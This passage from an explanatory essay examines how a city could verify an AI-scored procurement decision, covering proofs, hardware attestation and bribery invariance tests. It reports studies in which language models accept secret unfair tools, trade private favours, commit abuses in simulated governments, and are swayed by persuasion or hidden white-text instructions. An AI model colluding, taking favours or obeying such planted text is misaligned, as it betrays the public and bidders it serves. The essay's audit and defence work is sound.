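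The city also needs to know which tokens a proof covers. Sable covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and random draws from a seed fixed beforehand. FlashProve doesn't check random draws, and in its main benchmark it checked one token per request. It can check every token of an answer at about the same speed, but with a looser test that accepts some tokens other than the model's first choice, as Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Like other tolerant checks, this test is weakest when the model rates "37" and "38" almost equally. Strict checking doesn't work for answers from the ordinary model. None of 192 such answers matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position.

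*FlashProve-Next* leaves the ordinary model unchanged and proves only randomly chosen parts of its computation, within a tolerance for rounding. On a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds of chip time and came to 8 MiB. Checking proofs of this size takes about 10 milliseconds. But at the default settings, a provider can replace just under half the tokens of every answer and still pass. The design explicitly does not cover small changes to the output by someone who has run the full computation, such as an official who types in "38".

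For now, the city would do best to publish a zero-knowledge proof only for the price formula and the ranking, because that proof takes little computation. An auditor bound to secrecy can rerun the model to check the quality points.

All these guarantees also depend on the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers proved its security properties in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and wrote a slow checker in it. The fast checker that most people would use is a separate program without such a guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that a person still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they match the paper's claims.

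### Proving that the award meets a rule

A city can also prove that the award satisfies a stated rule, however the city arrived at it. If an official typed in B's 38 points by hand, the city could still prove that the award satisfies the rule "the bid with the highest total wins", but not that the model produced the points. Now suppose the official did nothing wrong, but the procedure fails to exclude companies convicted of fraud, and B is one. The city can prove that the procedure ran correctly, but not that the winner is eligible.

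Gabbay shows how to turn such rules into arithmetic. A true statement gets the value 0 and a false one a positive value. "*s* equals *t*" becomes (*s* − *t*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Number the bidders 1 to 3, let *w* be the winner, and take the rule "the winner is one of the three bidders, and the contract price equals the winner's bid". It becomes

(*w* − 1)² × (*w* − 2)² × (*w* − 3)² + (contract price − bid price)².

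If B wins and signs at 44, the value is 0 + 0 = 0. If someone raises the price to 46 after the award, the value is 4, and no valid proof exists. Gabbay's certificate contains the proof, the proposed action, the public data, an identifier for the rule, and the identity of the approved checking software and its settings. The receiving system refuses any action whose proof fails, so a payment office could block the inflated contract before paying.

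In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) bind a proof of this kind to a decision made with AI. A named authority publishes a rule that a computer can check, and the AI system delivers its answer with a formal proof that the answer follows from signed inputs under that rule. Before acting on the answer, the person or company responsible runs an independent checker and records a commitment to the query, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The proof stays sealed until an audit. They built working examples for tax calculation, a self-driving car's compliance with its rules, and the transparency of recommendations.

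These certificates take much less computation than proving a language model's run, because the rule doesn't involve the model. For the same reason, they can't cover the model's judgement. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, so a certificate can prove that the contract price equals the bid but not that the repair plan is convincing. Their certificates also don't prove that the inputs are genuine or that the rule is correct.

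Gabbay gives the same warning about rules. A certificate shows that an action satisfies the encoded rule, not that anyone encoded the right one, and a fault in the software that translates the rule into equations can have the same effect as a wrong rule. Suppose the council voted to give 70 points for price and 30 for quality, but a bribed employee encoded 60 and 40. A would have won by 92.09 points to 90.55 under the council's rule, with the quality scores scaled to match. B wins under the encoded rule, and the certificate is still valid. If the city publishes the rule, A's director can spot the switch by comparing it with the minutes of the council meeting. If the city keeps the rule secret, as *Accountable Algorithms* allows, somebody first has to persuade a court to open the commitment.

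## Hardware that signs for what it ran

An auditor who reruns the model sees the bids, and proving the model's computation takes dozens of times as much chip time as running it. The city can avoid both problems by running its purchasing agent on a processor that signs a statement of which software it loaded. This keeps the bids and the weights secret and may slow the work only slightly, but observers have to trust the company that made the processor.

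On an ordinary computer, an administrator can read and change anything in memory, so he could overwrite the model's "37" with "38". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the computer that the processor closes off even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the owner never gets, and hashes the software as it loads. The resulting hash, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a single line of the program. The processor then signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine processor, and the signed measurement is called an attestation.

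Intel's SGX protects a single program in this way, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Large language models run mostly on graphics chips. NVIDIA has extended the protection to these chips and the links between them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes.

### From start-up to the observer's check

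*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a design for a case much like the tender. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications, and wants to keep the model and the scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. The city could use the same design.

Before the tender opens, the city publishes a signed list of hashes of the approved model, the scoring instructions and the software in a public log. The protected machine then starts, and the processor measures what it loads. The program creates a new key pair inside the protected memory, and the processor's attestation covers the public key and a nonce, a random number that the observer has just chosen. Without the nonce, the city could present an attestation from last month, when the machine was running different software.

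When the bids arrive, ordinary software outside the protected machine hashes each file. It strips out invisible text and other places where a bidder could hide instructions, lists what it removed, and hashes the cleaned version. The protected program checks the second hash, adds the scoring instructions and runs the model. It then uses the secret key it created at start-up to sign the hashes, the scores and a timestamp from an independent authority.

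A's auditor checks this bundle by working backwards from the scores. She uses the program's public key to verify the signature on the scores, and the attestation to confirm that this key came from the protected machine. She then uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine processor signed the attestation. She already has the manufacturer's public key, because the manufacturer publishes it. Finally, she compares the measurement with the city's published list, and the hashes of the bids with the files the city received.

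So far she knows which program signed the scores. To conclude that the model produced them, she or someone she trusts has to read the program's code and confirm that it signs only what the model has just computed. If it does, an employee who types in "38" can't get a signature for it, because the program can't accept a score from a person. Checks based on a model's activations miss this kind of forgery.

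The cleaning happens outside the protected machine, so the auditor should repeat it on the original files. Bicakci concedes that no set of cleaning rules will catch every hidden instruction.

Attestation also doesn't stop the operator from running the agent repeatedly and publishing the run that suits B, so the measured program must still take its seed from a public beacon and produce output that doesn't vary with the machine's load.

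### What the signature binds

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, gave a compact definition of such a certificate. For a model *M*, an input *I* and an output *O*, the protected program returns *O* along with a signature on

("IOAtt", h(*M*), h(*I*), h(*O*)),

where h is a hash function and "IOAtt" is a label for this type of claim. The signature asserts that *O* = *M*(*I*). The attestation adds the measurement of the code that did the work. In the tender, *I* and *O* correspond to *x* and *y*, while the model and the code together make up *f*. The scoring instructions and the settings also belong to *f*, so the city must make sure that one of these hashes covers them.

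The same system can attest how someone trained a model. If the hash of the trained model matches the one in the tender's certificate, the auditor knows which data the model learned from and can search that data for examples that favour B. Attestation added at most 0.32 percent to training time on the small models that Duddu and colleagues tested.

A hash of the program may not cover secret data that the program loads after the processor has measured it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public program *f* that takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s*, and returns *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The attestation covers *f*, *x* and *r*, but not *s*. This suits the paper's purpose of proving that an agent's answers passed through a particular safety filter while keeping the agent private. But if a city loaded its scoring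 instructions as *s*, observers would learn only that the approved program had run with some instructions. The city would have to add a commitment to *s*.

The experiments by Jin and colleagues show another gap. Their protected program called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the attestation covered the program but not the model. A city that rents a closed model has the same problem unless the provider also runs the model in a TEE and passes on the attestation.

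*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers more of the procedure. Its scheme fixes each party's private input in a signed statement before the computation starts, then binds the weights, inputs, standing instructions and output together. The paper also claims that the hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. When the private value is a price, this is true only if the bidder adds a random number before hashing, as in a cryptographic commitment.

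### Inference provenance certificates

A company can also sign its records with a cheaper device. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes "inference provenance certificates" for organisations that run AI on their own computers. Each certificate records the time, the hashes of the question and the answer, the hash of the list of model weights, the device, the number of bits per weight, and the software version. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most office computers, signs the record, and a hash chain links it to the previous one. An auditor can then check the record in five steps.

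1. She checks the chain of certificates from the TPM's built-in key to its manufacturer.
2. She checks the TPM's signature on the record.
3. She checks that the software the TPM recorded is an approved version.
4. She compares the hash for the weights with the one the model's developer published.
5. She hashes the answer and compares the result with the certificate.

None of these steps checks whether the model was given the right input. If the city gave the model an altered copy of A's bid, the certificate would contain the hash of the altered copy and still pass. An auditor would need a sixth step, hashing the original bids and the instructions and comparing the result with the certificate.

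A TPM is also weaker than the protected processors described above because it doesn't run the model or shield the memory the model uses. An administrator who takes over the software after start-up may be able to get a false answer signed. Vinjam and Narukulla propose the certificates but report no tests of them.

### How much it slows the model down

Signing takes little time. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, one attestation took 23 to 32 milliseconds. Their models had at most 15 million parameters and some answered in under a millisecond, so attesting every answer added between 39 and 3,955 percent to the time per answer. It is faster to attest a key once and sign each answer with that key, which took under 5 milliseconds per signature. Much of the remaining overhead came from hashing the model again for every answer. At the hashing speed in those tests, the 64 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter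 model would take almost two minutes, so a program with a large model should hash it once, when it loads.

Jin and colleagues' system took 98 milliseconds to create an attestation and 5 to check one. Their agent and its filters took 25 to 38 percent longer to run inside Amazon's TEE than on an ordinary machine. The rental price rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, mainly because the whole program had to fit in protected memory. They simulated 210 attacks that changed the filter's code, the attestation or the answer, and the check caught every one.

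For large models, most of the cost comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips.

| Source | Hardware | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) | Intel processors | Under 10% of throughput, under 20% more delay |
| Same | NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% of throughput |
| *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) | NVIDIA Blackwell chips, unadapted software | 26% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200, standard software | 30–40% |
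| Same | NVIDIA B200, well configured | About 1–3% |

Asad and Grunseid traced the large losses on new chips to the way software sends them work. The arithmetic runs at normal speed, but encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each instruction the main processor sends to the graphics chip. In a small test program that sent 181 instructions per token, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions together, protection made it take only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they measured speed but didn't test whether the protection holds. *The Serialized Bridge* also found that adapted software recovers most of the loss.

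The attestation itself adds little to this. *EnclaveX* (2026) found no further slowdown from adding its own attestation layer to a protected machine. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison put the overhead of the certificates made by her employer, EQTYLab, at 10 percent of the computation.

Even the worst of these figures would add less than a dollar to the cost of scoring the tender. The protected mode on NVIDIA's chips also restricts their timers, which is another reason not to let the software pick its arithmetic method by timing several and using the fastest.

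### TRACE

In June 2026, OPAQUE introduced TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open format for hardware-signed records of what AI agents do. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In August it handed the format to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, so that no single company would control it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face that summer and argued that written policies and security settings do not prove which controls were in force.

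TRACE mostly combines existing standards. *TRACE v0.1*, the project's own page on the public Python software repository PyPI, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments.

| Part of the record | What it holds | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The time and the signed contents | EAT, within the RATS framework |
| Agent | Its identity | SPIFFE |
| Model | Developer, name, version, hash of the weights | AIBOM |
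| Hardware | Type of processor and the measurement | |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforced them | |
| Data | How sensitive they were | |
| Tools | Number of calls and a hash of their transcript | MCP, A2A |
| Build | How someone produced the software | SLSA |
| Appraisal | An outside verifier's verdict | EAR |
| Public log | Link to the record's entry | SCITT |

The sample lacks two hashes, one of everything the agent read and one of its final output. For the tender, such a record could show that the agent looked up three companies in the register under approved rules, but not that these bids led to this award. To use TRACE as a decision certificate, the city would have to add both hashes. The sample does include a hash for the weights of one of Anthropic's closed Claude models, but outsiders can't check it unless Anthropic publishes the correct value.

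*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026), by Siddique of OPAQUE, describes cMCP, a program that checks an agent's tool calls inside a TEE and issues TRACE records. A record shows which tools the agent called, the policy decision for each call, and which version of the policy applied. It doesn't yet cover what happens inside the tool, so if the company register returns a false entry about B, the record won't show that it's false.

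Siddique also proposes letting anyone produce records for free, while companies charge to vouch for them, much as certification authorities do for websites. He concedes that this would concentrate trust again. The format is still a draft and may change. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download such packages, so the count is a poor measure of how many organisations use it.

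### What observers still have to trust

An observer first has to trust the chip maker. If someone obtains its root key, or persuades its staff to certify a fake processor, they can produce attestations for software that never ran. An undiscovered flaw in the chip's built-in software could have the same effect. In Amazon's system, which Jin and colleagues used, Amazon itself measures the programs, so observers have to trust it. Trusting these companies seems reasonable for a city's tender, because a bus company that can bribe a clerk will find it much harder to corrupt Intel.

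The measured software is a more likely weak point, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. Jin and colleagues warn that a privately loaded agent could exploit a flaw to run its own commands inside the protected memory and avoid the safety filter. They recommend loading only text, such as instructions, and no executable code. Someone also has to decide which measurements go on the approved list. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps that list for its own system, and would prefer that an independent body keep it.

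It also matters who holds the machine, because researchers have defeated some of these protections with physical access to the hardware. Siddique says the guarantee assumes an attacker who works remotely or abuses an administrator's account, not one who has the machine. Observers don't want to have to trust the city, so it shouldn't keep the machine in its own server room. It could rent one in a data centre whose owner has no stake in the tender, though observers would then have to trust the owner and the people with keys to the building.

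A TEE can help with the record of inputs. An operator can switch off an ordinary recorder, but switching off one that is part of the measured program changes the measurement. If the program has only one entrance for data, everything the model receives passes through that recorder. However, the recorder can't record C's bid if a clerk holds the bid back, and it will sign the hash of a reference whether the reference is real or forged.

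### Why rival states may refuse it

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit what their data centres compute, and each offers attestations as evidence that it is complying. China would have little reason to believe an attestation from an American data centre, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies and Washington could order a manufacturer to certify a false one. China might also suspect that imported chips contain hidden functions. The United States couldn't rely on an attestation from a Chinese data centre either, because the Chinese government would have the machines and could have its best laboratories try to compromise them.

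Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty ways of governing AI systems in use and found none adequate against a technically strong state that runs the system itself. Ansari notes that states could set up shared certification authorities. Such an authority could control the signing keys, but each state would still have to check for itself that the chips work as designed.

The two sides could also run each computation on two processors, one from each side's manufacturers, and accept the result only if both sign it. A forger would need to defeat both processors, but the two would have to produce identical outputs, which is hard to achieve with different hardware. Bicakci suggests using several vendors for important decisions. Rerunning samples of the work avoids relying on a manufacturer's signature, provided that each side can use hardware it trusts for the check.

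### Cost and trust compared

| Method | Extra computation | Who else sees the data | What the observer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it again | At most about one more run per check, with the same software | The auditor | The auditor, or at least one honest party among several |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 40 to 95 times the original run | Nobody, in principle | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
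| Attestation | About 1–3% if well configured, up to 40% if not | Nobody outside the protected machine | The chip maker, the measured software and whoever has the machine |

When Bicakci compared these methods in April 2026, proofs for language models of useful size still seemed to require too much computation to be practical. FlashProve and Sable have since made them practical for short texts, but neither can handle a 900-page set of bids in one piece. For the quality scores, the choice today is therefore between an auditor and a protected machine.

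The city can also combine the two. In *EigenAI*, the operator publishes a signed receipt and an encrypted copy of the data. If someone challenges the result, the verifiers rerun the computation inside TEEs, and they manage the decryption keys jointly. With this arrangement, the city could let A's auditor repeat the scoring without showing her B's bid.

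## What it would take to show that no bribe influenced a decision

Suppose A's auditor has repeated the scoring and also got 38 quality points for B. B may still have paid for the thirty-eighth point, as A's director alleges. To test the allegation, she needs a definition of bribery that she can apply to a record.

A bribe is a benefit that someone offers or gives in exchange for a decision by a person or agent with a duty to act for somebody else. It can be money, a job or a favour, and can go to the decision-maker, a relative or the company that runs the software.

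A discount, unlike a bribe, is lawful because the benefit goes to the city, which the agent acts for. If B had cut its price from 4.4 to 4.3 million, it would have beaten A by 91.42 points to 91.07 with only 37 quality points. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) bases this distinction on the duty of loyalty in agency law, under which all the benefits of an agent's work belong to the party it acts for. In its example, a shopping agent's operator has secretly told it to prefer certain sellers. The user gets a suitable product but misses a lower price, so the agent is partly working for the operator.

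An argument gives the agent a reason that counts under the published criteria. If B writes that its service centre is four kilometres from the bus depot, that may properly raise B's score.

A threat makes someone worse off for refusing. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), a study of simulated governments staffed by language models, distinguishes bribery from extortion in its scoring guide. It defines bribery as exchanging value for a favourable decision or for breaking a rule, and extortion as obtaining value through threats, intimidation or abuse of authority. A threat can also decide a tender without reaching the evaluator. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), the investigation into the agency behind Albania's AI minister includes an allegation that someone kidnapped and intimidated a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a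 competition.

### Three versions of "no bribe"

The simplest version of the claim is that no offer of a bribe appears in the inputs. The auditor searches the bids and messages, and if she finds the salesman's offer of payment, the claim is false. If she finds nothing, the claim may still be false, because the operator may have left the message out of the log, or the salesman may have written "we look after people who look after us", which a search for sums of money would miss.

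This version is also too strict, because anyone could use it to spoil a decision. If any offer in the record annulled the award, C, which finished more than six points behind, could force a new tender by sending the agent an offer. A could do the same in B's name. An offer therefore justifies an investigation, but it is a poor reason to cancel the contract.

The second version is that the offer made no difference. The auditor removes it, runs the procedure again and checks whether

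*f*(*x* with the offer) = *f*(*x* without the offer).

This is the invariance test. If B's score falls to 37 without the salesman's message, A should have won. If it stays at 38, the message didn't influence the agent, although the salesman may still have committed a crime by sending it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents towards much the same property. Their decisions should follow the authorised evidence, whatever an outside party injects. Gensyn requires something similar of a judge for prediction markets. Given the true answer and the state of the world, the verdict must not depend on who has bet how much.

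A procedure can pass this test and still be bad. Gensyn jokes that a potato would be a perfectly neutral judge, since no bet can influence it. A purchasing agent that gave every bid 30 quality points would also pass.

The third version is that no benefit reached the agent or its operator. An agent with its own payment account can include the account's statements in the record, but the record does not cover the private lives of the city's staff. Albanian prosecutors allege that officials at the agency behind the country's AI minister received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. To find such payments, investigators need bank records, property registers and witnesses, and even these can't reveal a job that B has promised for next year. They may also turn up innocent benefits. If B has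 sponsored the city's summer festival for ten years, someone still has to show that B did so in exchange for the contract.

A certificate can therefore help most with the second version. It supports the first only to the extent that the record is complete, and it hardly supports the third at all.

### Running the invariance test

The test is easiest when the offer is a separate message that the auditor can delete whole. Even then, one pair of runs can mislead her, because deleting text shifts everything after it and the same seed may produce different words for reasons unrelated to the offer. She should therefore run both versions on many seeds. Suppose the agent gives B 38 points on 60 of 100 seeds with the message, but on only 20 of 100 without it. The message then tripled B's chance of getting the point that won the contract.

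She also has to find out whether harmless text has the same effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) measured how seeing an earlier score, which should be irrelevant, affects a model that grades answers. In one condition, the share of answers accepted fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B. An offer of 38,000 euros might therefore raise a score to 38 because it contains the number 38. The auditor can check this by replacing the offer with a sentence about a depot of 38,000 square feet. If the score stays up, the model was reacting to the number rather than the bribe, though the award is still unsound.

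Only changes that help the party behind the offer should count as a failure. The city may well want its agent to exclude any bidder who tries to bribe it. Deleting the offer would then change the result, and the strict equation would fail even though the agent had behaved properly. An agent that excludes such bidders must check who sent the offer, or A could get B excluded by forging an offer from B.

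An offer inside a legitimate document is harder to test. Suppose B's bid includes "two weeks of training at our factory in Italy for your project leader". Training is worth something to the city, so B would deserve a lower score without this sentence, and a drop after deleting it wouldn't show that the private benefit mattered. The auditor can instead rewrite the sentence so that the city gets the same training but the project leader doesn't get the trip: "two weeks of training at our factory in Italy for a mechanic whom the city selects by lot". If the score falls, the private benefit probably mattered. But this test requires the two versions to be equally useful to the city, which the auditor has to judge and B's lawyers will dispute.

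If nobody knows where the offer is, the auditor can rerun the decision with one page left out at a time. At a dollar or two per run, checking 900 pages of bids costs 900 to 1,800 dollars for one seed. This will produce many false leads, since most pages contain something that deserves points, and it can miss an offer that B has spread over several pages.

The same test works for other claims about influence. To test for discrimination, the auditor changes only the applicant's sex or origin. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) tested five models this way. Each model played a professor receiving requests for papers, data and CVs, and the study varied the requester's region and academic rank. In a pilot, the models judged one request at a time and approved them all. The main experiments made them choose between requesters. Someone testing a purchasing agent should likewise have it rank bids, because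 a preference that never makes the agent reject a bid can still affect which bid it ranks first.

*When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tested the effect of hidden instructions by comparing how many scientific papers 13 models accepted with and without manipulative text. This case is easier than bribery because an instruction to the reviewer has no legitimate place in a paper, so the tester can delete it.

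### The routes a bribe can take

| Route | In the tender | What closes or narrows it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the inputs | B's bid contains an offer | Complete record, invariance test | Veiled offers, signals outside the record |
| Into the procedure | B pays the employee who writes the instructions | Commitment before any bid arrives | Bribes paid before the commitment |
| Into the choice among runs | The operator reruns the agent until B gets 38 | One seed from a public beacon, repeatable output | Little, if both work |
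| Into the omission of evidence | A clerk holds back C's bid | Receipts for bids, a recorder outside the operator's control | Evidence that nobody submitted |
| To the human who signs | An official awards the contract to B whatever the agent's ranking | A certificate that covers the final award | His reasons |
| Through an expected reward | An official hopes B will hire him one day | Nothing in the certificate | Nearly all of it |

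The procedure is the most attractive target for a briber, because a single payment can influence every later tender. Transparency International points out that someone who bribes an official usually wants an exception to the rules, whereas someone who bribes a developer changes the rules. The invariance test can't detect a bribe to the developer, because the inputs contain no offer to remove.

The city can make such a bribe less useful by having several people who don't know each other write scoring instructions from the council's criteria. Suppose five people do this, and A wins under four versions while B wins only under the official one. Investigators would then know whom to question, though the result wouldn't prove corruption, since the official author may have thought harder about repairs. Training can also give a model a preference for B that appears in none of the instructions, which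 is much harder to find.

Evidence can be missing from a record that nobody has altered. The Albanian entrepreneur's alleged kidnappers wanted him to withdraw, and a bidder who withdraws out of fear leaves no gap in the log.

The route through the human who signs depends on whether the agent's output affects the award. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) examines this question for a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions. A hint in the data can bias the model, and a fixed rule in the same system may also use that hint to override the model. Both lead to the same decision, so no one can tell from the decision alone which happened. In the tender, the auditor can change the agent's scores and follow the new ones through the rest of the process. If B wins whatever the scores are, she can learn nothing about the award from even a perfect certificate for the scoring.

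She can do this only for the parts of the process that run as software. If an official makes the final choice, the certificate should record the agent's ranking, his decision and the reason he gave. This at least shows when he departs from the ranking, so A can ask why he did so in this tender and not in the previous nine.

An expected reward leaves the least evidence. Officials may know that B tends to hire those who were helpful, so nobody needs to make an offer. The auditor can test whether the agent favours B by swapping the names of A and B throughout the bids. If the 38 points go to the bid now under B's name rather than to the same repair plan as before, the agent does favour B, perhaps because of a note in its memory from an earlier tender. No similar test exists for the official who wrote the instructions.

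### Searching a record that must stay secret

Somebody has to find an offer before the auditor can remove it, and the record may contain thousands of pages of bids, emails and staff notes that A's director isn't allowed to read. The parties can instead agree on a program that checks the whole record and returns only "yes" or "no". This is a modest version of the digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagined.

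The program might combine a search for payment details with a language model that looks for any benefit offered to a person in connection with the award. It runs on a protected machine, which checks the record against the certificate and signs the answer together with the program's hash. A's director sees only a one-word answer and can verify that the agreed program produced it from the full record.

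If the program is public before the bids are due, B can reword its offer until the program outputs "no". If the bidders choose the program afterwards, A may propose one that is really designed to extract B's secrets. The city can avoid both problems by having an outsider write the program, publishing a commitment to it before the tender, and opening the commitment after the deadline. B could still bribe the outsider to show it the program early.

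The parties also have to limit the number of questions, because even yes-or-no answers reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Suppose B's price is a whole number of thousands between 3 and 5 million. If A can ask "Is B's price above 4 million?" and keep halving the range, it will find the price in at most eleven answers.

The program will make mistakes, and S P and Kumaraguru's study suggests how many. A language model judged whether passages from the simulated governments showed corruption, and people judged 200 of the same passages without seeing its verdicts. The majority of the people agreed with 82 percent of the model's flags, and the model flagged 74 percent of the passages that the majority considered corrupt. The people agreed with one another only 82 percent of the time, so part of the difficulty is that corruption is hard for people to judge too.

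Suppose a checking program finds 74 percent of bribes and wrongly reports a bribe in 1 percent of clean tenders. How much its answer should change an observer's mind depends on how common bribes are.

| Chance of a bribe before the check | After "no" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 89% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 43% |

After a "no", a bribe is about a quarter as likely as before, which is useful but far from proof. Where bribes are rare, most "yes" answers are wrong. The 1 percent false-alarm rate must also apply to the whole record. If the program divided the record into 500 passages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would raise at least one false alarm in over 99 percent of clean tenders.

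The table may still be too optimistic because bribers adapt. Resimić (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, warns that corrupt bidders who learn which signs trigger an alarm can avoid them. Programs that learn from known cases also get better at finding similar cases but continue to miss other kinds. Resimić adds that apparent flaws in an AI tool that Britain's Serious Fraud Office used to support its investigations have led people to question past convictions.

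A bare "yes" also doesn't reveal the reason for it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that check documents against deliberately incomplete records. It scored each finding by the reason the model gave, because models can easily raise a flag for the wrong reason. A checking program might answer "yes" because it mistook B's discount for a bribe. After a "yes", the machine should therefore release the suspicious passage to an auditor bound to secrecy, who can read it and run the invariance test. Nobody reads anything after a "no", so the parties should plant offers in test records beforehand and count how many the program finds.

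B can also try to influence the checker. White text telling it to answer "no" might work on a checking model as well as on a purchasing agent, so the program should treat any text addressed to an AI reader as a reason to answer "yes".

### Do language models respond to payment or favours?

Few experiments have offered a purchasing agent money for a contract and compared its decision with and without the offer. But researchers have studied several related kinds of influence, and models differ greatly in how much these affect them.

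Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closest to an invariance test in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They took problems from six sets of maths questions, generated solutions with deliberate errors, and asked language models to score each solution from 0 to 5, once as it was and once with an added sentence meant to persuade. One of the seven kinds of sentence appealed to reciprocity: the solver had put effort into the solution and trusted that the score would reflect it.

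All 14 models gave wrong solutions higher scores under some kind of persuasion. The appeal to reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of four models and six problem sets. Where it worked, the rise averaged 2.34 percent. On B's 37 quality points that would be 0.87 of a point, nearly the one point that decided the contract. An appeal to the grader's own past judgments raised scores more, by 3.55 percent on average. Larger models weren't much more resistant, and instructions to guard against persuasion only partly helped.

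These sentences offered the models nothing, so the experiment doesn't show that they would take a bribe. The models were also poor graders, since several gave the faulty solutions more than 3 points out of 5 even without persuasion. But the result does suggest that a briber may not need to offer anything. If a polite reminder of a favour raises the score, B can get its point without making an offer that a search would find.

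*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents a secret tool that gave them an unfair advantage. Each model received ten offers in a row in one conversation, and the researchers repeated the sequence 20 times in each of two versions. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. It still refused when the researchers told it that other players already had the tool and that ethics didn't apply to a game between AI agents. When they applied growing pressure to all four models, only GPT-4.1 changed its decision.

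A refusal in one setting doesn't guarantee a refusal in another. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents worked under a manager and could trade private favours. When the manager's role was unpaid, only one of the six models, Claude, made such deals, at a rate of 20.0 per 100 agent-rounds. When the role was paid, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and four other models started making deals. GPT-4o made none in either case. According to the paper, outsiders can hardly tell whether a given deal is corruption or ordinary politics, and tests with a single set of incentives can miss weaknesses that appear under another.

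S P and Kumaraguru found the same sensitivity to circumstances. They had agents run ministries, courts and central banks under three systems of government, and counted the runs in which the judging model found a clear abuse such as bribery, theft or nepotism. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened in none of ten runs under a coordinated system with an elected parliament, and in six of ten under one modelled on the American federal government. For GPT-5-mini the rates were 30 and 42 percent. Qwen3.5-4B reached 100 percent under every system. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that institutions matter more than the choice of model, except for models that nearly always fail. Ten runs are few for such a conclusion, since a model that commits a clear abuse in a quarter of all runs would still have ten clean runs in a row about 6 percent of the time.

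Money influences models when it goes to the user they serve. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether to accept payment on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about one euro, while Mixtral refused any sum for enduring pain. Most models switched sharply from refusing to accepting as the sum rose. Payments to the user aren't bribes, but a tester could look for a similar threshold in a purchasing agent by raising an offer to it step by step and noting the sum at which a score changes.

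Such a tester should also check whether the model is reacting to the money or imitating a person who would. *Artificial Effort* (2026) has a suitable design, with four conditions: a promise of pay for each correct answer, a request to behave like a human, both, and neither. It runs each model 20 times on each task.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated online business, and all of them spent part of their budget on suppliers that defrauded them. Claude Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4.0 percent of its contacts with such suppliers, and GPT-5.6 Sol after 31.7 percent. The amounts spent on these suppliers varied so much between the five runs that the ranking of most models is uncertain. An agent that is good at spotting fraud might still take a bribe, because taking a bribe means betraying someone else, not being deceived.

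Because results range from never to always, a city can't rely on a general finding about language models. It has to test the exact version it has committed to, with its own instructions and with offers like those a bus company would make.

### Corrupt uses of AI in government

Research on governments has paid more attention to people who corrupt an AI system than to systems that take bribes. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines corrupt use as the intentional abuse of AI systems for the private benefit of people entrusted with power. Its examples include a system that directs funds to favoured regions or political constituencies, and a model skewed towards a predetermined result.

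This definition and the invariance test cover different cases. If B hides an offer in its bid and the agent responds to it, the offer has influenced the decision, but no official has abused anything. If a mayor has the agent favour districts that voted for him, that is corrupt even though nobody made an offer. The definition also depends on intent, which a certificate can't record. A certificate can show that a line in the instructions led to B winning the contract, but not whether the author took money for it or just liked service centres.

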